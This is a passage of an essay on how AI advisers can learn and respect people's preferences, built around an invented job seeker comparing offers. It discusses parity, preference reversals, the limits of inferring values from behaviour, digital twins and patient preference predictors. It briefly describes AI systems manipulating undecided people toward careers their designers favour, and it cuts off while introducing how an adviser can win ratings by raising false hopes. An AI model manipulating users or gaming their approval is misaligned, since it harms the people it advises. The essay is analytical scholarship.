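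This argument is fairly persuasive about desserts, although someone could still argue that the diner can't detect a tiny difference. It is much less persuasive about careers, because Ana hasn't tried any of the three jobs. Wang's main example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Wang thinks the choice would have stayed hard even if the student had known exactly what he would contribute and how much she would suffer. Many people share that intuition, but it is hard to test because nobody has had such knowledge. Ana can at least learn more about her options. If a month of shadowing people in both jobs narrows the range of raises that leave her undecided, some of her hesitation came from ignorance.

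The other explanation is vagueness, which the philosopher John Broome has defended. Just as no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, perhaps no exact raise makes B better than C. Somewhere between €500 and €10,000, "B is better" goes from unclear to clearly true. On this account, the argument's first step, that neither job is better, isn't true, because whether one is better has no settled answer. The chain of small improvements also looks suspect, because a similar chain would prove that a single grain of sand is a heap.

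The table of weights fits this account just as well, with each row as one way to make "better for Ana" precise, so we can't use the mathematics to decide between parity and vagueness. Chang distinguishes them by arguing that people can settle a borderline case of baldness arbitrarily, but that there is always something wrong with tossing a coin between options on a par. Wang disagrees, and would happily toss a coin between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. If Wang is right, tossing a coin between careers may seem wrong only because careers matter more.

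An adviser mainly needs to know whether Ana is ignorant, because if she is, more research would help her. Under either parity or vagueness, the adviser has no best option to report. Chang proposes that when the reasons a person finds in the options don't settle the choice, she can create a new reason through an act of will. If Ana commits herself to meaningful work, she gains a reason to take C that she didn't have before. Someone who prefers the vagueness account could describe the same act as drawing a line where none existed.

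A ranking with gaps can also cost Ana money. Suppose she has accepted B+. Her preferences allow her to swap it for C, and later to swap C for B, but after both swaps she is €500 a year worse off. Some theorists use sequences like this to argue that rational preferences must be complete. But Ana can avoid this loss by remembering what she gave up and refusing anything worse. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues also argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that a rational agent doesn't need complete preferences.

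### Jobs that change the person who takes them

Parity would remain even if Ana knew all about the jobs. The philosopher L. A. Paul starts instead from something Ana can't know. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines an invitation to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that it is wonderful and that nobody can understand it without trying it. But they are vampires now and judge the life by vampire standards.

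Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also changes what they care about. Her main real-life example is having a first child. Suppose C is a job caring for hospice patients. Ana can read about the work, but she may be unable to imagine what years of it would be like for her. It could also change how much she cares about money, her family or her own comfort. Her score of 1 for C on meaning is then a guess, and by the time she finds out whether it was right, her idea of a meaningful job may have changed.

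Other people's experience can help with the guess. A system with records of thousands of hospice workers could tell Ana how people like her have fared. Paul objects that someone who decides such a matter on statistics alone leaves out her own point of view. That seems too strict, since Ana can make the statistics part of her own view, as patients do with evidence about a drug. The vampires raise a harder problem. If most hospice workers are satisfied, the job may suit them, or it may have taught them to want what it offers. (The ones it didn't suit may also have left before anyone asked.)

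The philosopher Richard Pettigrew answers both parts of the problem in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). Ana can assign probabilities to the value that C would have for her, as she would with an uncertain bonus. To deal with the change in her values, she can judge each job by a weighted average of how much her past, present and future selves value it. The numbers here are invented, and each future self has spent ten years in the job she is judging.

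| | Past Ana | Present Ana | Future Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer B | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Offer C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, B wins by 0.622 to 0.610. If Ana moves a tenth of the weight from her present self to her future self, C wins by 0.640 to 0.632. Ana might consult her past self if, for example, she spent her twenties training for work like C and feels that she owes that younger self something.

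Pettigrew's method shows that transformative choice doesn't rule out a standard. Once Ana has set the weights and put all her selves on a common scale, the method gives an answer. But she has to set those weights now, before any job has changed her, and another of her selves might object to them. Paul would instead have Ana ask whether she wants to discover who she would become, which an adviser can suggest she consider but she has to answer herself.

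### Preferences formed in answering

In a 1991 paper on asking people about their values, subtitled "Is there anything in there?", the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff suggested that people have ready answers to familiar questions but only a few basic values to draw on when a question is new. The answer to a new question doesn't exist until they work it out, and the wording of the question can influence it. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews the evidence for this idea, including experiments in which people's rankings reversed when researchers asked for them in a different way.

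Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems model this process in three steps. A person first evaluates the options separately by each thing they care about, then tries to combine those evaluations into a ranking, which may still have gaps, and finally decides. A system that models these steps can use Ana's reasons, as well as her past choices, to predict how she would respond to a new offer.

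Preferences can be constructed without any options being on a par. Ana could finish an interview with a complete ranking and keep it for the rest of her life. Someone who thinks preferences are constructed claims only that she didn't have the whole ranking when the interview began. A defender of the first view could call the Woodward-Clyde committee's second thoughts about degrees a better measurement, but on the construction view the members had no ideal number of degrees to measure until somebody asked for one.

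*The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, July 2026) uses this idea to argue that people will remain necessary for some tasks however capable AI becomes. The argument depends on what the paper calls target emergence, where a target is whatever determines what counts as success. In some tasks, the paper claims, the target becomes definite only through the interaction. The argument doesn't depend on people being needed to correct AI's mistakes, and the paper accepts that better AI may remove that need. It also doesn't depend on the fact that people may want to take part in order to learn or to keep responsibility. Target emergence can happen in three ways, illustrated here with Ana.

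- Revealed: Ana already has a standard but can't put it into words until she sees some examples.
- Refined: she starts with a broad aim, such as living near her family, and makes it more exact, such as living within an hour of her father.
- Constituted: she asks for the best-paid job near home, reads about the hospice, and decides that she should be choosing by the kind of work instead.

An ordinary optimizer keeps the initial target $G_0$ throughout. In Fourati and colleagues' model, the next target is $G_{t+1} = \Phi_G(\mathcal{H}_t)$, where $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the whole history of the interaction, including what the system has shown the person. Two people who start with the same $G_0$ could therefore end with different targets if they see examples in a different order.

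Even a system that could predict where Ana will end up may not be able to take her there directly. Fourati and colleagues accept that prediction can replace questions for revealed targets, where the answer already exists. For the other cases, they imagine someone who asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop and who would, after many drafts, come to prefer a cosy neighbourhood café. If a system predicts this and draws the café immediately, the person may reject it even though the prediction was correct, because they haven't made the comparisons that would have led them to want it.

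They also argue that small prediction errors add up. A system that predicts each turn of a conversation correctly 95 per cent of the time will get all of a 20-turn conversation right only 36 per cent of the time. But the system only needs to predict the conversation's conclusion, and many different conversations might reach the same one.

Suppose the system presents the café with an explanation so good that Ana accepts it at once. Fourati and colleagues reply that the interaction has still taken place, "compressed into a single persuasive exchange". This makes their claim harder to refute but also weaker. If reading one convincing page counts as taking part, a person could be necessary and still contribute very little. Their reply leaves a more modest claim, that Ana has to come to accept the standard herself and that whatever brings her to accept it may also shape it.

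The paper proposes an experiment but doesn't report one. People would start with similar aims, see different sequences of suggestions, and might end up with different standards. Fourati and colleagues recognise that this result wouldn't be conclusive, because ordinary changes of mind can look the same.

### Telling Ana that there is no winner

An adviser that accepts parity should be able to tell Ana that B and C are on a par. Wang argues that current AI agents can't recognise such cases because of how they choose. The planner in a self-driving car, for example, adds up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and takes the path with the best total. Comparing totals always produces a winner or a tie. Another common method keeps every option that no rival beats on all goods. It would keep all three of Ana's offers, including A, which loses under both sets of weights. Evenly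 split probabilities don't reliably indicate parity either, because they could come from ignorance or from a real tie.

Wang suggests an ensemble, a group of reward models with slightly different weights that must agree before the agent treats one option as better. The two rows in Ana's table work this way. Wang doesn't test the idea, and it leaves open how many sets of weights to include. One set that seemed reasonable to Ana at the start ranked A first, so if that set is permissible too, A is a candidate again. Somebody has to decide which weights are permissible, and if the range is too broad, the system will classify nearly every choice as hard.

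A language model can already generate text that describes a choice as hard and explains why. Wang regards this text as a prediction of how people talk about such choices, and doubts that anyone has the data to make the prediction reliable. A record that Ana chose Lisbon over Barcelona doesn't show whether she already preferred it, picked it at random, or came to prefer it after long thought.

Forms that force an answer make this worse. Suppose a form makes Ana choose between B+ and C many times, and each time she mixes her two sets of weights in some proportion, with every proportion equally likely. She will pick each job half the time. A reward model fitted to her answers would rate the jobs as equally good, although another €500 on B+ still wouldn't put it ahead on both rows. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the system will model a perfectly rational person who answers this way as error-prone.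 In their version of the assistance game, a system that is certain of its estimate and models the person as error-prone will never leave the decision to her.

Their solution is to let her answer that she can't choose. Then, if she is rational, leaving the decision to her is at least as good as acting for her, according to each of her utility functions. This doesn't guarantee that the system will defer, and the result fails if she makes mistakes and the system is overconfident. In a simulation, their program recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 choices in which the simulated person could keep more than one option. Real people would need to recognise when they can't choose, which Wang thinks is hard to ask of a whole population.

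### Keeping a shortlist

A system that finds no winner can give Ana a shortlist, but it needs a rule for what to leave out. Suppose an offer D scores 0.56 on both rows, between B and C each time. No rival beats D on both rows, so a rule that removes only dominated options keeps it. Another rule that Benavoli and colleagues discuss keeps only options that come first on at least one row, so it would remove D. Ana may want to hear about D because it is a compromise, so the first rule seems better for advice.

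Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that a shortlist only postpones the problem. To act, a system must apply some hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily, or ask the person, and it can't ask about everything. The objection is serious for an agent that makes thousands of choices a day, and Wang agrees that a self-driving car can't keep handing control back to its driver. It matters less for Ana, who changes jobs every few years and can decide between two offers herself. The agent that books her flights could pick at random between two seats she has no preference about.

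Wang also considers whether an AI agent might resolve a hard choice as people do, by revising what it cares about. No known system can do this the way people can, and Wang is unsure that anyone should build one that could, since its new objectives might conflict with ours. It also wouldn't help Ana, because she would have no more reason to take C if her adviser decided to care more about meaning.

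### Working on the standard together

If Ana's preferences are still forming, the adviser will influence them whatever it does, perhaps even by the order in which it describes the offers. Fourati and colleagues warn of "target collapse", in which a system keeps showing people the same few options until their standards become alike. They count influence as manipulation when it undermines a person's ability to notice it, question it and change course. They recommend letting users compare alternatives, return to earlier versions and see how their standard has changed. The adviser could, for example, keep a dated list of what Ana said mattered, so that she can ask why free time disappeared from it in the third week.

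They also distinguish a stable standard from one the person endorses. Ana's weights may stop changing because she has made up her mind, or because she is tired of the conversation. Their test for convergence therefore requires that the target has changed little for some time and that Ana approves of both the target and what the system has produced.

Ana can't learn from more discussion what a transformative job such as hospice work would be like, but she might learn something from a week of volunteering, and she could ask the employer for a trial period. The adviser could also find people who left such jobs, since the work may have changed those who stayed.

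### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. A general-purpose assistant would then aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than to satisfy Ana's preferences. They still accept reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. One danger they have in mind is close to Ana's case: an AI could manipulate people who haven't yet formed a career preference into the careers its designers programmed it to regard as best.

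A good careers adviser checks the salary, discloses who is paying for the advice and doesn't push a client towards a job. An adviser can follow these role norms without a complete ranking of Ana's offers. The rubrics of the third view don't require one either, but role norms also cover what the adviser does when it has no more advice to give.

Wang replies that the norms of a role can produce hard choices of their own. Suppose Ana is excited about C, and the adviser knows that many people leave hospice work within two years. A good adviser should be both frank and encouraging, and there may be no exact way to weigh one against the other. Wang is right that norms don't remove incommensurability. But they may make it less troublesome, because a slightly too gentle warning does less harm than a wrong choice of career, and some norms cover how to handle a hard choice, such as by leaving it to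 the client.

For Ana, a reasonable adviser would drop A if she accepts both rows of weights, check whether B's office is about to move, and help her try out the work at C. If she still finds neither job better, it should say so and let her choose. If she takes C, the adviser would need to ask whether she did so because she has committed herself to meaningful work or because she tossed a coin. It could use a commitment when she asks about housing or savings, but it would learn almost nothing about her values from a coin toss.

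## Is there a stable ranking, and can data reveal it?

On the first view, Ana had a ranking before anyone asked, and enough questions should uncover it. On the fourth, she made part of it while choosing. Measuring her ranking works only if her answers stay roughly the same however an interviewer asks, and if her behaviour shows which choices express her values and which are mistakes. Experiments since the 1970s have cast doubt on the stability of people's answers, and a theorem shows that behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes.

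### Two bets and two rankings

*Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) describes three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. Each student chose between the two bets in each pair and later put a price on every bet separately. One bet in each pair was likely to win a modest amount, and the other was a long shot at a bigger prize. In one pair, reported by Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), the safer bet had a 97 per cent chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The long shot had a 31 per cent chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. On average, the safer bet is worth $3.85 and the long shot about $3.93.

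Students who had chosen a safer bet over a long shot often put a higher price on the long shot, even though they ought to have put the higher price on the bet they preferred. This is a preference reversal, and one student's answers to two bets for points show it clearly.

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11 in 36 | 1,600 | 150 | about 385 |
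| Bet B | 35 in 36 | 400 | 100 | about 386 |

He chose B over A all three times, but he priced A at 500, 650 and 550 points and B at 400 every time. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's excerpt from a half-hour interview, Lichtenstein asks whether he is satisfied with his bids and choices, and he says he is. But if he acted on them, someone could sell him A for 500 points, let him swap it for B and buy B back for 400, leaving him 100 points poorer and with neither bet.

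The effect also appears outside student samples. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the work in Las Vegas and found reversals both for bets that make money on average and for bets that lose it. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that proper controls would make the effect disappear, but it persisted in the experiments they published in 1979. Reversals also occur in moral judgments. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with 719 people on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. The way the researchers asked could change which of two actions people judged more moral.

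Ana could run into the same trouble. Her interviewer asked what meaning score she would value as much as a pay rise, which is rather like asking for a price, whereas her employers want her to choose.

### Noise or a faulty question?

One defence of the first view is that people have a stable ranking but report it with random errors. Suppose the student really prefers B, and each answer, whether a choice or a pair of prices, independently reflects this with probability $q$. The chance that he picks B three times and prices A higher three times is $q^3(1-q)^3$, which is never more than 1 in 64. But Lichtenstein interviewed him because of his reversals, and in a large group somebody will produce an unlikely pattern by chance, so this is only weak evidence against random error.

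The direction of the reversals is better evidence. If choices and prices are equally noisy, choosing the safer bet but pricing the long shot higher has probability $q(1-q)$, and so does the opposite mismatch, so the two should be about equally common. But in the experiments that became famous, most reversals involved a higher price for the long shot. Noisier prices could explain some of the imbalance, but not a group in which most people choose the safer bet and most also price the long shot higher.

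A better defence is that the pricing question distorts his answers. This fits Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards. If they don't adjust far enough, they price the long shot too high. The student would start at 1,600 points for A and come down to about 550, while for B he would start at 400 and stay there. Choosing between two bets gives him no such starting point. On this account he does have a stable preference, for B, and the interviewer should stop asking him for prices or learn to correct them.

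This is plausible, but his six answers don't show that pricing is the method that gets his preference wrong. His prices may be right, and he may choose B only because he would feel foolish if he gambled and lost. Or he may have had no preference until someone asked, and formed a different one each time.

The experiments don't rule out a good deal of stability. The researchers deliberately gave both bets in a pair about the same average value, and no one thinks the student would pay 2,000 points for A. People probably have firm rankings of options that differ a lot and looser rankings of options that are close, as B and C are for Ana. Still, the student's lowest price for A was a quarter higher than his price for B, so options can count as close even when their prices differ by that much.

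### With unlimited data

Christiano used a thought experiment to test whether an AI system could learn which answers to trust by watching people for longer. The system has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any possible series of experiences, and it must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" because real systems have far less to work with, but he thought even this version remained wide open.

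A system with the table can do whatever Ana would do. But Ana wants something better than what she would choose unaided, so the system has to know which parts of her behaviour not to copy. Greater accuracy, the usual goal in machine learning, doesn't help with this, because a model that reproduces her mistakes is more accurate than one that doesn't. Christiano concluded that a theory of her mistakes is the main part of the job, and doubted it would be any easier to write down than a complete model of her behaviour.

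Inverse reinforcement learning usually relies on a simple theory of human error, such as that people follow a sensible plan but make random mistakes. Christiano accepted that this works in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally, such as driving. It probably won't work for designing a city or running a company. By the same reasoning, a system could learn from Ana's bookings which flights she likes, but her career offers only a handful of decisions to learn from, and nobody knows which of them were mistakes.

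One could reply that people have limited time and attention, so their easy decisions deserve more trust than their hard ones. Ana keeps her hand out of a fire because she values her hand, but if she picks a poor pension after skimming a 90-page brochure, she was probably short of time. This accounts for mistakes caused by complexity, but it helps less with mistakes caused by fear or temptation, which people can make even when the choice is simple. Watching Ana also can't reveal a value that never affects what she does, such as an ambition she is too embarrassed to act on or mention.

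### One refusal, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person using a reward function and a planner. The reward function $R$ gives every action in every situation a score from −1 to 1. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into behaviour, so it contains all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. The person's policy $\pi$ is what they do in each situation, and a planner and a reward function explain it if $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the system is given all of $\pi$, so further observation would add no information.

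Ana's refusal of a promotion last year gives a small example, with two possible actions.

| Planner | Score for accepting | Score for declining | Predicted action | What would have served her best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the higher score | 0 | 1 | Decline | Declining |
| Takes the action with the lower score | 1 | 0 | Decline | Accepting |
| Declines whatever the scores are | 0 | 0 | Decline | Either |

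Every row predicts what she did, and if she goes on refusing promotions for 20 years, every row will predict that too. The planner in the last row would give the same result with any scores. This is the whole proof of Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, which states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

Hedging can only partly protect Ana. When scores run from −1 to 1, the wrong action can leave her as much as 2 points worse off than the right one. The system can limit her expected loss to 1 point by tossing a coin, but it can't do better without knowing more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result by Tom Everitt and others that whatever a system does, there is a reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

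Most readers will find the last two rows of the table contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the rule scientists use to favor simpler explanations over contrived ones, fails to rule out those rows. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity.

The explanation that Ana wants nothing and simply declines is among the simplest. A program can work out her behaviour from any correct explanation, so no correct explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour. Adding to that description that nothing matters to her takes only a few more characters.

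We can also reverse the values in the true explanation of Ana's behaviour by putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and having the planner cancel it with another. Her predicted behaviour stays the same, and the program is barely longer. So even if the true explanation were the simplest of all, one with exactly opposite values would be almost as simple. This is the most damaging part of the result, because a system that chose the reversed explanation would work against her.

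Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any explanation we would find sensible is more complex than the contrived ones. They don't prove this, but they give good reasons. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to include how strong each bias is, and for whom. It also has to specify what counts as a bias, which people disagree about both between and within cultures. Some people change their minds about it after hearing an opposing argument.

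The result depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but only by knowing that explanation first. Occam's razor still fails if simplicity is measured by a program's running time as well as its length.

Their poker example shows that the rival explanations can be natural. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds both of the remaining tens. He has been betting very confidently, but she calls instead of folding. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Calling is a rational way to pursue either goal, even though the two goals are opposites in this hand.

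### Assumptions that break the tie

Assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as acting sensibly have to supply what the data can't. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. For example, the first view's formula, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, assumes that the reliability $\beta$ is positive, so that Ana picks better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the explanation with reversed values, which would otherwise fit equally well because replacing $\beta$ by $-\beta$ and the utility $u$ by $-u$ leaves every probability unchanged. Nearly everyone would accept this assumption, but it is too crude on its own because it treats every mistake as random.

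Other assumptions could help. A system might trust the choices people make when they know the facts, such as the choice Alice would make if Bob showed her his cards. It might count regret as evidence of a mistake, or assume that certain influences, such as the digits of a social security number, never express a value. It could also examine how people reach their decisions. If Alice's decisions came from a program that estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when it was good, she would evidently be trying to win money. But that inference requires knowing which quantity in the program represents her chance of winning, and nobody has labelled the corresponding quantities in a human brain.

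People infer one another's wishes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. The theorem counts against the claim that data alone can find Ana's ranking, but inference may still work when it draws on such assumptions. Ana could also have a complete ranking that her behaviour can't reveal. A defender of the first view could therefore give up the claim about data and keep the rest.

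The broad assumptions are easy to accept, but Ana's case depends on more specific ones. If her refusal of the promotion was a considered choice, it implies that she weights free time more than a third higher than pay. Weights of 0.21 for pay, 0.29 for free time, 0.20 for family and 0.30 for meaning would fit, and they put B ahead of C by 0.61 to 0.54. If she refused because she was afraid of managing people and now regards that fear as a weakness, the refusal isn't evidence of how she weights free time. Her interview weights then stand, and B leads C by only 0.57 to 0.55. A system can't tell from the refusal which explanation is right.

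The division between values and mistakes also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose Ana buys something after seeing an advert. The advert may have told her about a product she likes, or it may have got her to act against her own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a system overrides a person's values when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves those values badly. Nobody can apply that test without already knowing the values. It also oddly implies that failing to make Ana perfectly rational counts as overriding her values. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their model does not yet account for self-determination.

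### Digital twins

A system could avoid the whole problem by predicting what Ana would say, without trying to explain it. A digital twin, in this sense, is a language model that uses a large amount of information about one person to answer new questions as that person would. In 2024, Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 people from interviews. People don't always give the same answers when asked twice, so a fair benchmark for a twin is how closely people match their own earlier answers. On questions from the General Social Survey, an American study of attitudes, the twins reached 86 per cent of that benchmark.

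*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that figure along with results for Twin-2K-500, a collection of more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Its twins predicted answers they hadn't seen with an average accuracy of 71.7 per cent, about 87.7 per cent of the human benchmark. This implies a benchmark of about 82 per cent, which measures how closely people agreed with their own earlier answers.

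That is a fair amount of stability, more than a strong version of the fourth view would suggest, but it may still be too little for Ana. If she had an independent 82 per cent chance of repeating each of five interview answers, she would repeat all five only 37 per cent of the time, and one changed answer was enough to move C ahead of B.

An accurate twin may also contain very little information about the person it represents. Suppose 70 out of 100 people would choose a job near home. A model that predicts this choice for everyone is right 70 per cent of the time, but it doesn't distinguish between them. Wang, Hunt and colleagues looked for this weakness by reconstructing 12 behavioural studies with the twins. The twins could reproduce average effects but carried little information about who differed from the average. Newer models and richer personal information improved some results, but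 not reliably enough for researchers to survey fewer people.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar gap. Across 17 tasks from the same collection, six models had accuracies between 67.8 and 72.0 per cent. But on individual questions, most correlations between the twins' answers and the real people's were below 0.30, a level that accounts for only 9 per cent of the differences between people. In about half the tasks, the correlations were no better than random matching might produce. The twins did much better at reproducing the pattern of one person's answers across several questions, though some of that pattern is common to nearly everyone.

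The twins were also too rational. In a decision about a vaccine, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse, apparently because harm from acting seems worse to them than harm from doing nothing. In five of the models, 0.2 to 9.4 per cent of the twins refused. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 known effects of this general kind.

This is an advantage only if the twin keeps Ana's values and drops only her mistakes. Some people sincerely believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and for them refusing the vaccine expresses a value. A twin that accepts it on their behalf treats that value as an error, though nobody decided that it should and a user would have no reason to notice.

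Simpler methods can do better than language models when the system has a person's own decisions on the same subject. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), giving language models 20 of a person's decisions led to little or no systematic improvement in predicting that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same examples predicted the other decisions with 82 per cent accuracy, or 76 per cent in a version that allowed for indecision. So the 20 examples contained enough information about the individual, but the language models failed to use it.

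The weighted sum from Ana's interview also holds up well. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) compares predictors of people's views on how to allocate donor hearts. Language models that could read participants' written explanations were no more accurate than a weighted sum estimated from their answers. On average, community members gave the largest weight, 0.37, to life years gained per donor. The weighted sum was more accurate for participants who had written explanations, perhaps because they had taken the survey more seriously. These results support the measuring techniques of the first view, but the researchers had chosen the short list of goods to be weighed. Finding out what belongs on Ana's list is much harder.

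### Patients who can't say what they want

Prediction matters most when nobody can ask the person. If a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, relatives usually try to decide as the patient would have. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that such surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly only about 68 per cent of the time.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of demographically similar people. Critics objected that this ignores the patient's own reasons. Brian Earp and colleagues then proposed P4, a personalised version that would train a language model on material by or about the individual, such as emails, interviews and health records.

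Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answer their critics partly with early results. They haven't finished testing a full version of their own preference predictor, but a prototype that other researchers built with somewhat different methods reached an accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. A separate study, Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports about 70 per cent for GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. In one of Cheng's experiments, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five sample questions to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off.

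These systems seem to do about as well as relatives, which is useful for patients who have none. But Earp and colleagues cite evidence that a predictor using only basic demographic data could match human surrogates. If so, 70 per cent accuracy doesn't show that a system has learned anything specific to the individual, and digital twins give reason to suspect that it may not have.

Nobody can check a prediction against the wishes of the patient it concerns. Earp and colleagues point out that there may be no record of what the patient wanted, and that the patient may die. Patients who recover may answer differently from how they would have answered before the illness. Researchers therefore test predictors on healthy people and imagined illnesses. These tests measure agreement with answers to hypothetical questions, which may be the unfamiliar kind that people have to make up an answer to on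 the spot.

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that if the patient's messages contain a relevant statement, the family should read it for themselves, with its date and context, because training a model on it loses information about whether the patient was joking or upset. Marchegiani adds that if the messages contain nothing relevant, the model relies on patterns from the general population while still sounding like the patient. The paper's alternative is to use AI to find the relevant statements and show them word for word, leaving the family and doctors to weigh them.

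The dilemma leaves out cases where the evidence is weak but not absent. A patient who never mentioned ventilators may have left 50 remarks about independence, doctors and an uncle's last months, which together are better evidence than any one of them. A model could combine such remarks, while a search tool would only list them. Marchegiani's warning about false confidence is harder to answer, because a family can't tell from a fluent reply whether it is based on 50 remarks or none. A predictor that showed its evidence, and gave no answer when it had too little, would address much of this objection.

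Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the worry that doctors and relatives might feel obliged to follow a very accurate predictor, even when they believe something else would be better for the patient.

The P4 project has since moved closer to Ana's situation. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes an assistant for patients that learns from their responses to structured scenarios. It is meant to capture how priorities such as comfort, independence and a longer life shift with the circumstances. Such a system can ask the patient whether its guesses are right, which removes the most serious part of the checking problem.

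### Values or surface features

A predictor can also be right about every past choice for the wrong reason. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, even if the wait for an appointment is longer. By coincidence, all these doctors practise family medicine. An assistant that has learned the coincidence will recommend only family doctors, when it should recommend doctors of any specialty who explain things well.

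The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose and then removes them.

1. A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user. The user always prefers an option that combines one value with one surface feature, such as avoiding harm and formal language, over an option that combines another value with the opposite feature, such as justice and informal language.
2. The model then has to predict a choice in which the features have changed places, so that avoiding harm now comes with informal language and justice with formal language.
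3. The researchers count how often the model predicts that the user will stick with the value.

A model that followed the underlying value every time would score 1, and one that guessed would score 0.5. Across nine models and about 12,000 test questions, the average score was 0.30, and every model scored below 0.5. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised their scores somewhat, but they stayed below 0.5.

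The value and the surface feature explained the user's past choices equally well, so strictly speaking the models made no mistake. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, and a shopping assistant could easily face it. Most people would break the tie by assuming that someone cares more about avoiding harm than about formal language. The models favored the surface feature about seven times in ten. That figure may not hold for current systems or real users, because the study used invented users and models from 2025 or earlier, and in real histories a value and a surface feature rarely coincide perfectly.

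If two features coincide in every choice, 40 choices contain no more information than five about which one mattered to the patient. The assistant could instead ask one question, about a surgeon who explains everything carefully, and the answer would show whether the specialty ever mattered.

### Predicting an answer and knowing a value

Even a perfect predictor would not answer Ana's question. For Lichtenstein's student, it would predict that he would choose B but put a higher price on A, as he did. Someone who wanted to know which bet was better for him would learn nothing more from the predictor than from the student himself, and would still have to decide whether to trust his choices or his prices.

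If the wording of a question changes Ana's answer, an accurate twin's answer will change with it, so whoever writes the question will have some control over the recommendation. Asking the twin the question in many different ways would at least expose the problem. If it gives the same answer every time, that is some evidence of a stable preference, provided the twin is as sensitive to wording as Ana is. Zhang and Ma's results suggest it may not be, since their twins hardly responded to some influences that sway people.

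Ana can also respond to a prediction, which the twin can't do for her. If the adviser tells her that she would probably choose C, she may recognise a preference she hadn't put into words, or she may decide that the choice comes from a wish to impress her old teachers and refuse to act on it. The adviser learns more about her values from either response than from the prediction. As long as she is there to answer, the adviser should ask her about its prediction.

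## Does approval today match what the person values later?

An adviser that asks Ana about its predictions can also ask her to rate its advice. The third view depends on the rating she gives on the day she gets the advice, and so does any training that rewards a system for its users' ratings. But Ana cares about how the next ten years go, and she may rate the advice differently after living through some of them. A foresight rating is a person's evaluation of advice before they know its consequences, and a hindsight rating is their evaluation once they know them.

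### How an adviser gains by raising hopes

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define the difference formally. Let $\theta$ stand for what Ana values, and $z$ for her state of mind after talking to the adviser, including what she now believes. Let $EU(s, z; \theta)$ be the total value she can expect, with later years discounted, if the world is really in state $s$ and she acts on $z$. The foresight value of the advice is

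$$V_{\text{fore}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\bigl[EU(s, z; \theta)\bigr],$$

where $b$ is Ana's own belief about the world. The hindsight value is

$$V_{\text{hind}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\bigl[EU(s, z; \theta)\bigr],$$

where $P$ comes from a model of the world that doesn't depend on what the adviser told her. Ana's state of mind appears in both formulas because it guides what she does. In the foresight value it also determines what world she thinks she is in, and the adviser can change that by talking.

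Suppose there is a 50% chance that B's office will move away from her family. With equal weights, the move would cut B's score from 0.60 to 0.35. B is then worth 0.475 to her on average, compared with 0.55 for A.

| What the adviser tells Ana about B's office | Her choice | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
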